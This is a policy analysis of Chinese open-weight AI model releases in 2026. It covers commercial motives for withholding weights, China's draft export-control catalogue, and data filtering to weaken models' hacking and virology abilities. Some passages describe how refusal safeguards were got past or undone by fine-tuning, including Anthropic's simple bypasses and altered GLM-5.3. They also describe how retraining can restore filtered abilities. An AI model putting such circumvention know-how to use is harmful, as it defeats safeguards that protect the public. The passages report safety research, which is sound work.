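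Then, on 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Alibaba reversed itself and announced that Qwen3.8 would have open weights. According to The Strategist, this was probably because Xi Jinping had just called for openness. According to The Decoder, Alibaba was probably trying, at least in part, to disrupt Kimi K3's momentum. Both could be right, and a third possible reason is that Alibaba had found a way to charge for an open model. All three would fit an announcement that week, so the timing doesn't show which of them mattered.

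Alibaba kept the promise but restricted commercial use of the Max model. On 3 August Alibaba (2026) put Qwen3.8-Max on its API and said the weights would follow the next week. A developer's notes, *Qwen 3.8*, date their upload to 8 August. On 14 August Alibaba formally opened the series, including Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. It released that model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but gave Max a custom one. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, a business that sells the Max model as a service, or builds an AI work assistant on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also came with a custom licence, and users on its download page asked why (Hugging Face, *Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?*).

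The published Max model is also not quite the one that Alibaba sells. The download handles text only and cannot answer without first reasoning at length. Customers of the API get image input, quick answers and built-in tools as well, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

### Danger or revenue

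Danger does not explain which models Alibaba withheld. The company held back harmless models, and it published a model more dangerous than one it withheld.

Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max and, within a few months, published those of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.7-Max scored 21.6 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6, close to the 59.0 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the two Qwen models scored 74.5 and 86.6. These skills are much closer to writing exploits than most of what a language model does, though they are not the same.

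Alibaba's choice of what to withhold also suggests a commercial motive. It published the text model, including its coding skills, and kept image input and convenient features for paying customers. If it had been worried about cyberattacks, it would have withheld the coding skills or tried to weaken them, and could safely have published image input. The model card reports results on 31 benchmarks, none of which tests whether the model would help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, though Alibaba may have run such tests privately.

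The Wan series of video generators is an even clearer case. Alibaba published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 under the Apache licence, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then offered versions 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only through its API. More than 100 developers supported a GitHub request asking whether Alibaba would release the weights of Wan 2.5, but it had not done so by April 2026. As with ByteDance's closed generators, fear of mass harm is an unlikely motive, but a better video generator can earn money from advertisers and film-makers, and Alibaba went on selling access to it.

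Revenue is a simpler explanation than safety for Alibaba's closed video generators, and it also covers the company's closed image and language models. Safety may have been part of Alibaba's thinking, since people use video generators for fraud and for sexual images of real people, and filters on a hosted service reduce both. But this is a different concern from mass harm, and it fits poorly with leaving Wan 2.2 available to download. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company withheld the weights of its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November, so the open-weight release in August had not set a new rule.

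### When danger costs money

A dangerous release can be bad for business, so a company might withhold one out of self-interest. Danger and revenue may therefore not be rival explanations for withholding weights.

Legal risk is one reason to keep weights private. If an attacker used a published model to shut down a hospital network, the victims might sue its developer, and regulators might investigate. Few courts have ruled on how far a developer is responsible for what strangers do with its weights, and that uncertainty gives a careful company another reason not to publish. Legal risk is a stronger deterrent for Alibaba, which has a great deal to lose, than for a start-up that a large judgment would bankrupt.

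Misuse of an open-weight model could also drive away customers, such as a drug company that buys Qwen from Alibaba's cloud and learns that the same model helped somebody grow a virus. Alibaba seems aware of such worries. When it launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had strengthened safety in its latest models amid concern about the cyber risks of open-weight AI, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). Chinese developers may also risk losing access to the American market. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had turned towards banning open-weight models by country of origin. One serious attack traced to a Chinese model would help supporters of a ban, which would hurt every Chinese developer that releases weights.

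These costs are real, and they make the third premise more plausible than it would be if conscience were the only reason to give up the income from a release. But they don't reliably increase with the danger. The income arrives within weeks, while a lawsuit may never come, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no account records and may have altered the model beyond recognition. A ban would hurt all Chinese developers, so each has an incentive to leave caution to the others. Some customers' distrust is also a reason to publish, since the foreign companies that distrust a Chinese service are the ones that most want the weights.

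A company can also reassure its customers by announcing extra safety training, which costs less than withholding the model. Most of the reassurance goes to people who will never retrain the model, and the training does little to prevent misuse by anyone who does. Reputation therefore gives a company a stronger reason to look careful than to give up a profitable release.

DeepSeek's policy is probably the best evidence that reputation matters. The company published it five weeks after CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda. But the Chinese government had proposed its export controls in October, so embarrassment was not the only pressure.

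### What revenue alone would do to the lag

If revenue were the only reason to close models, the lag would depend on the most capable developer that still gained more from publishing than from selling. Suppose the strongest Chinese laboratory trains a model three months behind the closed leaders and keeps it private for six months, until a successor is ready. Its weights would be published nine months behind the leaders. If another laboratory, five months behind, had few paying customers and wanted attention, it would publish at once, and the lag would be five months. If that laboratory became successful enough to close its models too, the lag would depend on the next most capable laboratory that still published.

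Such a lag could grow for as long as successful companies stopped publishing their weights faster than new ones caught up. If a competitive model becomes so expensive to train that only companies with large sales can afford it, new companies will stop entering, and the lag will lengthen even if no one has considered the danger. For now, they are still arriving. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026, the day before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.

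A lag of this kind could also shrink quickly. Alibaba had kept its flagship closed, but within days of a rival's launch it promised open weights, and it published them three weeks later. A price war, a better licence or a disappointing quarter could prompt any of these companies to do the same. Software makers who had counted on a year to patch their products might have only a month.

The protection would also depend on which abilities sell rather than which are dangerous. Customers pay most for models that write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, so a company would keep those models closed, and some hacking ability would stay private as a side effect. Detailed knowledge of pathogens sells very little, so a company guided only by revenue could publish a model that was mediocre at programming but excellent at virology.

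## State support for open weights and China's proposed export controls

The fourth premise is that a government will not push companies to publish dangerous models, or will stop them from doing so. China matters most because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In 2026 Chinese officials encouraged openness and also drafted rules they could use to restrict it.

### Why the Chinese government has favoured open weights

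Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng estimates that China has a twentieth as much as America, and that ratio may not improve soon. According to figures cited by Cheung and Wang, the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. Publishing weights partly makes up for the shortage, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models on their own hardware and at their own expense. American limits on chip sales to China cannot stop those developers from doing so.

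Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers, because any chipmaker can adapt its hardware to a public model without asking the developer. Most AI developers write software with CUDA, Nvidia's tools for its own chips, so even a fast rival chip is hard to adopt. Liang told investors that Chinese products were quickly eroding this advantage, though matching one Nvidia chip still took four from Huawei. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026) that a team led by a Shenzhen research institute used Huawei chips for DeepSeek V4-Pro's post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a trained model behaves.

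The Chinese state itself uses open-weight models. With the weights, a ministry, a bank or the army can run a model on machines that have no outside connection and train it further on classified data. Cheung and Wang write that a foreign hosted service is less attractive because it takes the data out of the country, can't be inspected, and may be cut off at any time. A Chinese one solves the first two problems, but its owner could still withdraw it. The Strategist notes that Anthropic did cut international access to Claude Fable 5, and that Z.ai published a large open-weight model the next day.

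Open weights can also bring China influence abroad. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based in the city and promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago to lend money. The new organisation mainly offers models, many of which countries can already download. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

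Only some of these aims require publication. A ministry that wants to run a model offline can ask the company for a private copy, and a chipmaker can get the weights under contract. But reaching a start-up in Nairobi that no Chinese official has heard of does require publishing the weights. China can also give friendly governments easier access without publication. In October, ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted answers in which the commerce ministry promised members of the Shanghai organisation easier terms for importing Chinese AI technology. If officials decided that a model was dangerous, they could keep many of the benefits of openness without letting everybody download it.

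### Xi Jinping on openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source. In the same speech, he warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency plans, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

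Some foreign commentators took the speech as a promise to keep publishing, but Webster thinks they overlooked what Xi said about risk. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development was openness and the second was awareness of risk, and he closed by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster traces this emphasis on both openness and risk to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development.

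Xi's words also commit the government to less than the English translation suggests. He used a slogan from a 2017 AI plan, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"). According to The Strategist, state media have applied it to cloud computing, datasets and, in March 2026, AI chip design. Chinese speakers don't usually distinguish "open source" from "open weights". Officials could therefore stop companies from publishing frontier models and still claim to support open source, as long as companies kept releasing smaller models and software tools.

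Xi's speech also does not look like an order to publish weights. In a statement from a high-level meeting at the conference, the chair called an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI but also asked governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property. ByteDance has kept its flagship models closed throughout. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8 soon after Xi spoke but withheld those of Qwen4-Max in November. If officials objected, they did not do so in public.

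So the half of the premise about government pressure holds up fairly well. Official encouragement may tip a decision that is already close, and it gives every Chinese company a respectable reason to publish. There is no public case of officials leaning on a developer to release a model that the developer considered dangerous. (Such pressure would probably be private, so the absence of a case is weaker evidence than it would be in a country with a freer press.)

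### American motives

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI around the world while keeping it from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". It also encouraged American developers to publish open models, on the grounds that these could become global standards, but left the decision to each company.

Cheung and Wang argue that the United States has no legal tool for controlling Chinese open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect.

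By July 2026, Washington was debating bans and labels for AI models based on their country of origin. A ban would keep Chinese models out of American products, but it would do little to stop criminals abroad, or those in the United States who already have the files. It might also create a bigger market for American open-weight models such as Muse Spark Open, which would give American companies another reason to publish. US policy, like China's, favors openness but does not require it.

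### Proposals to sort models by danger

Chinese legal scholars have worked for several years on rules that would regulate open-weight models according to risk. Chen Bing, of Nankai University, presented one version in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under this version, developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology related to national security would in principle stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

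Huang Li's proposal comes closer to the argument that dangerous models will stay private. She wants the government to keep a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the last criterion would forbid almost every good programming model already available, since finding flaws is an ordinary part of programming. Officials could not apply the rule until it specified a level of ability and a way to test for it.

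CNAS's main worry about any such scheme is also that officials will misjudge some models when nobody can measure dangerous abilities reliably, and that a dangerous model that passes will spread worldwide.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the case for graded rules to the public. Cheung and Wang concluded in August that the government was converging on such rules, but they said the idea was being discussed among scholars and party media and had not yet reached legislation.

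In July, before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang date the report to 7 July, while CNAS places it nine days before the speech, which would be 8 July. Time zones may explain the difference.

*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a post by Webster in the newsletter Transpacifica, goes through the Reuters report passage by passage. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks. Two of them said that participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models, and two said that any limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear when or whether the limits would take effect. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft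 of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Webster points out that a limit on an open model could mean either that the company trains the model to be less capable before publishing it or that it holds back the strongest version. Only the second would lengthen the lag in all areas.

Alibaba and ByteDance were invited even though they kept their best products closed at the time, so the meetings cannot have been only about published weights. Inviting them makes more sense if officials worried about foreigners acquiring Chinese technology than if they worried mainly about criminals running models without supervision.

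### What Announcement 48 proposes

The draft of 16 October, Announcement 48, would add to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances and a much longer list of restricted ones, which companies may export only with permission.

Officials have revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. ChinaTalk (2026) describes it as a set of dependencies that China can use as weapons, because recent additions have mostly covered rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where Chinese companies dominate world production. Officials added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*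 (2026).

China's draft revision of its technology export catalogue would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

Large models fall mainly in the licensed group. A company would need permission to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

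- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same figure that Meta's framework uses and that appeared in an American executive order of 2023;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it is "globally leading", which the draft defines as ranking in the world's top ten on a public evaluation.

The core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A company could sell access abroad through an API, an app or a website without a licence, because the model stays on its own servers. Installing the model on infrastructure outside China would count as an export. If the company owned that infrastructure, it could get a licence automatically.

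Two provisions protect open weights. The first exempts technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release or academic papers, so nobody would need a licence for the Kimi K3 weights already on the internet. The second, for models not yet published, is the ministry's promise of automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology. The ministry described the process as 即报即出, which means roughly that the export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it.

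The ordinary licensing procedure is much slower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) explains that an exporter of restricted technology must first apply for a letter of intent, and local officials have 30 working days to decide. The exporter can then negotiate and sign a contract, after which the commerce ministry has another 15 working days to grant the licence. The two reviews can take nine weeks, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model's launch. The procedure is also designed for exporters who sign a contract with a foreign buyer, which a company that uploads weights to a public website does not do.

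The draft has separate entries for cyber technology, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the American law firm Akin. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also ban exports of high-performance agents for use in such settings. AI-assisted technology for discovering software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it reached set benchmarks, because both defenders and attackers use it.

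Most of this is only a proposal, but the registration requirement took effect on the day of publication. The announcement by China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), requires companies to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

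Companies must register their exports but do not need the ministry's approval. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which officials had required registration while a draft was still open for comment, and thinks they want better data before deciding what to license. It is less certain that companies must register when they publish weights, and they have to judge this for themselves. An open-weight licence does let people abroad use Chinese technology, and the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, a question ChinaTalk suspects may be aimed at open-source releases.

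Comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue had appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a Korean law firm's note dated 1 December, says the final scope is still undecided. Jincheng Tongda & Neal therefore warns companies not to treat the automatic licence as an exemption they already have.

### Which models the tests would catch

The table entries below illustrate the three tests with three models that Chinese companies have published. The entries are based on ChinaTalk's 20 October review of Epoch AI's training and size estimates. The draft would exempt these models because they are already public, but successors of the same size and standing would face the same tests.

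| Model | 10^26 training operations | Two trillion parameters | World top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Below | Above, at 2.8 trillion | Very likely; it led a ranking for front-end coding within a day of launch |
| DeepSeek V4 | Below | Below | Possible, for example on usage or training efficiency |
| GLM-5.3 | Below | Below | Possible on some measures |

The largest released Chinese model took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first threshold, so no such model currently reaches it.

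The second threshold, two trillion parameters, covers Kimi K3 and, by ChinaTalk's count, three other Chinese models, including Qwen3.8-Max. Chinese companies often build models that use only a small part of the network for each word. This saves computing, so the number of training operations understates these models' ability, and total size is a better guide. But a developer that wanted to avoid a licence could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. Others will soon pass the threshold anyway. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters.

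ChinaTalk finds the third test the vaguest. The draft does not specify which organisation's ranking counts, and a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, training efficiency or safety. Akin notes that the rank applies at the time of export, so a model that is outside the top ten when a company finishes it could be in the top ten by release day. Rankings also often differ from one another.

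None of the three tests measures how much damage a model could help someone do. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, although British and American evaluators found it well behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks and hackers reportedly thought it too expensive. GLM-5.3 built working Firefox exploits but is below both numerical thresholds, as is DeepSeek V4. Safety is also one of the criteria, so a model ranked among the ten safest in the world would need a licence for that reason alone.

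Size and computing power are crude tests, but they are easy to check, and companies can't dispute them for months as they could the results of a hacking evaluation. The biggest models will also often be the most capable. A regulator could sensibly use size to pick out models and then test those for dangerous abilities. Under the draft as described, however, open releases would get an automatic licence instead of being tested.

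The cyber entries address danger more directly than the model entry, and they might matter more if officials read them broadly. It isn't clear whether a general-purpose model that can write good exploits is a "technology" for generating malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to consider a product's measured performance, its actual functions and the purpose they designed it for, which suggests that the entry might not cover a chatbot with some hacking ability. If officials decided that it did, the model would fall in the banned group, where automatic licences are not available. Technology for finding vulnerabilities is in the licensed group, so a company might be able to publish even that with an automatic licence.

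The gap is wider in biology. The draft would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by altering their genes or by passing them repeatedly through host cells or animals, and National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) finds no exceptions to that ban. But the ban covers laboratory methods. Huang's proposal would have covered how much information about pathogens a model contains, and Akin's list of the AI entries includes nothing tied to that.

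### Security, intellectual property or the power to refuse

The ministry gave security as its reason. According to Global Times, its spokesperson said that AI able to write and modify malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and, in the hands of non-state actors, could threaten "the shared security of humanity". The argument that developers will withhold dangerous models rests on a similar concern. But the spokesperson's example comes from the cyber entries and doesn't explain why a model should need a licence for being large or popular.

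ChinaTalk groups frontier models with chip designs, among the proposed controls that seem mainly meant to protect intellectual property. It puts malicious code in a separate group that is meant to protect state security. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited both national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies. The registration rule on foreign ownership is also consistent with protecting Chinese technology. ChinaTalk connects the rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

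The distinction may matter less to Chinese leaders than to outsiders, since Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. But it matters a good deal for the lag. To protect intellectual property, officials would restrict the models that rivals would most like to copy, and these overlap only in part with the models best at attacks, which officials would restrict if they were guarding against attacks.

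Neither motive fits automatic licences for open-sourcing, though. Publishing weights gives every competitor much of a model's design, so a government that wanted to protect it would be unlikely to approve publication on request, and a government afraid of misuse would not do so either. The provision makes more sense if officials have not yet decided to restrict anything and want to know what companies plan to release, with a legal power to refuse already in place. Thorbecke interprets the proposal this way in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, with officials leaving the supply of open models alone for now while making clear that they could cut it off.

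The draft is largely consistent with Webster's view from August that the government had not settled how to balance openness and control. Cheung and Wang correctly forecast graded rules. Most AI would remain free to export, some would need a licence and a little would be banned, much as Chen had proposed. They also expected frontier models to face a security review before release, which has so far proved wrong. The Strategist predicted a mixture of open and closed models, with China less willing to share one of unprecedented power. That willingness remains untested because the draft's licence for frontier models is automatic.

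Companies have also kept publishing weights since October, which suggests that the draft has not stopped open-weight releases. On 22 October iFlytek published the weights of Spark-X2.6, which has 293 billion parameters, far below the size threshold. On 4 November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading open-weight model, though it is unclear whether the company registered first. In the same weeks Tencent and others weakened the cyber abilities of models they were about to release, perhaps in response to the draft, CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda, or both.

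### What might make officials refuse

Webster considers several dangers that could turn the Chinese government against open weights, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would do so. Anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to pass identity checks on platforms the state monitors closely, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

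A cyber threat to China is more plausible. If a Chinese company published a model as capable as Mythos Preview, criminals or hostile governments could use it to attack Chinese systems. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also bring blame from abroad, as the Covid pandemic did. Webster adds two reasons why this concern might come later than outsiders expect. China was already very exposed to sabotage and espionage, so AI changes the form of the problem more than its size. Attackers also need skilled people and computing power, so a high benchmark score may not alarm officials by itself.

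In biology, he thinks a proof of concept could get leaders' attention, ideally one from a laboratory rather than an outbreak. Even then, they might choose something short of a ban. Chinese rules on generative AI already cover training data and later training, so officials could require companies to remove dangerous material before publishing their models.

Chinese officials may also be relying on their companies' lag behind American ones. If the best American models are about six months ahead, unexpected dangers should show up in America first, giving Chinese officials time to block the next Chinese release. This is reasonable for visible dangers, but less so for a danger that American companies notice and keep quiet about, or for a criminal use that investigators take a year to trace.

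Six months is also a short time for a government to agree on a rule. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the commerce ministry was meeting companies by early July, the draft followed in October, and in early December China still had no final catalogue. In an emergency, officials could act faster by telephoning the handful of companies concerned. Webster has no doubt that officials could stop a release, by legal or other means.

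Announcement 48 could shorten the lag at first and lengthen it later. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for published models gives companies a reason to release any model above the thresholds before the catalogue is final. After that, an automatic licence that worked as promised would add a few days at most, but ordinary review could add up to nine weeks, or more if officials asked for changes. Some companies might then find it easier to sell access through an API, which needs no licence.

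A refusal would have a much larger effect. If officials had blocked the strongest Chinese releases, the lag in December 2026 would have been about six months instead of three. The longer lag would have resulted from a government order rather than the developers' own caution.

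## Publishing a model with dangerous abilities removed

A developer worried about a model can build it to be bad at the dangerous task and then publish the weights, rather than publishing it whole or keeping it private. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all said they had weakened their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. If the method works, dangerous abilities could stay limited to monitored services for longer, even as companies keep publishing weights.

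### How data filtering works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. With data filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject before pretraining. The model then knows little about the subject, so someone who removes its refusals still has to teach it that material.

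The main public experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, some with filtering and some without. The filtering was meant to leave models knowing little about a set of biology topics, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, that serve as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

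The filter first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. It kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of them, and flagged the rest. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then decided which of the flagged documents to remove. The process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of the total.

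On one form of the test, in which a model rates each possible answer without being shown the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores, but by less than circuit breaking, a technique applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

Filtering did much better once the researchers attacked the models. They fine-tuned each one on up to 305 million tokens of the biology text that the filter was meant to exclude, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models with the best existing defences. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Ordinary users would therefore not undo filtering by accident, as they can undo refusal training.

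The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text could still affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

### What the experiment leaves open

Ten thousand adjustments is a lot compared with earlier experiments but little for a determined attacker. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number the model was pretrained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could run a longer one for little extra money.

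They think good teaching material would be harder to get. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text that really taught weapon-making would need rarer expertise. Lermen's team undid the refusals of a Llama 2 model for under $200, whereas an attacker here might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help, which would stop many small groups. A state laboratory could pay, but it has its own biologists and less need of the model.

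Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the researchers gave a filtered model the abstract of a relevant paper, it answered questions about the paper well. Circuit breaking helped, and combining it with filtering worked better than either defence alone, but no model's defences held against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right papers could read them, so a model that only looks things up adds little. This argument is weaker for a model that can compare twenty papers and explain to a novice why an experiment failed.

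The results also may not apply to much larger models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 350 times as many as the models in the experiment, which were weak even for their size. A strong model might work out part of the missing material from the general biology it retains.

Filtering also doesn't work for every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and got models that were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at removing precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

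### Why hacking is harder to filter than virology

A developer can remove material on the genetics of dangerous viruses from a programming assistant without affecting most users, who never ask about it. The loss falls mainly on biologists, some of whom need the material for vaccines. Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. A programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it. Penetration testers break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do.

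The material is also scattered through ordinary training data. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found cyber content and vulnerability-research tasks in its general training text and its reinforcement-learning environments while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro. In these environments, a model practices tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. A developer that filters only text from the web would miss the practice tasks.

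Z.ai's experience suggests that a model's cyber ability depends heavily on practice. The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2, that every gain came from later training, and that cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected". The model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The model card's word "emergent" makes this sound more accidental than it was, because Z.ai had also let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

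An attacker could therefore try to restore hacking skill by the same route. An exploit either works or fails, so a computer can check thousands of attempts immediately and without an expert. Nobody can practise growing a pathogen that way. OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss to hack better in 2025 and achieved little, so this kind of retraining isn't easy even for a rich company. But GLM-5.3's gains a year later show that the right practice can more than double a model's score without a new base model.

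### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

The four Chinese developers handled the danger differently.

| Model | What the developer did | Weights | Who tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August) | Delayed the weights for a security review | Published | Z.ai and its partners; later Anthropic |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Removed cyber text and practice tasks | Published on 4 November | Moonshot |
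| Tencent, Hy4 (November) | Limited cyber training to defence | Promised for later at launch | Tencent |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max (November) | Removed offensive cyber material | Kept private | Alibaba |

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. It did not announce removing any dangerous abilities. Selected security partners got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their most capable hacking models.

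Z.ai also used the model's skill for defence. Working with Chinese security teams, it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company set up a public ledger and began notifying the affected projects. At launch it had disclosed 53 of the vulnerabilities and was keeping the rest secret while the projects worked on them. Two weeks is very little time for volunteers to fix that many, though a project can patch a flaw before anyone announces it.

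Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is included when the weights are published.

Anthropic later tested how well the safeguards held. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 could discover flaws and build complete attacks from them, and that fairly simple techniques got past its safeguards. Anthropic also produced an altered version that refused less and kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open weights look dangerous. Still, the high exploit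 scores that Z.ai itself published support the finding that the model can build attacks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with its hacking ability intact. The review added about two weeks to the lag, which gave defenders more time and may have helped the projects that Z.ai had warned.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the measured effect of a filter

Moonshot published the most useful figures. It removed cyber material from its training text and practice tasks, kept general coding material, and compared the resulting model with a similar unrestricted version. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the restricted model scored 81.0% and the unrestricted one 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

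The restricted model failed 19% of the time, twice as often as the unrestricted version (9.5%), but it still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3. The filter therefore removed less ability than Moonshot would otherwise have gained between the two models, whose weights came out 100 days apart. If that ability grew steadily, filtering set Moonshot back by less than 100 days. This is a rough estimate, because scores near the top of a test can hide large differences in skill.

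Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures when it announced them, and they describe the model before anyone else has modified it. For an open-weight release, the most important comparison is between the two versions after an attacker has retrained both to hack. If a little retraining brought the restricted model back to 90%, the filter would mainly inconvenience people who use the model unmodified.

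Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models, the company could publish a model as good at hacking as the best of them and still meet that aim. If the frontier includes only open-weight models, the limit is stricter. Either way, the limit rises as other companies release more capable models, and the filter is a way to stay under it.

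### Hy4 and what Tencent removed

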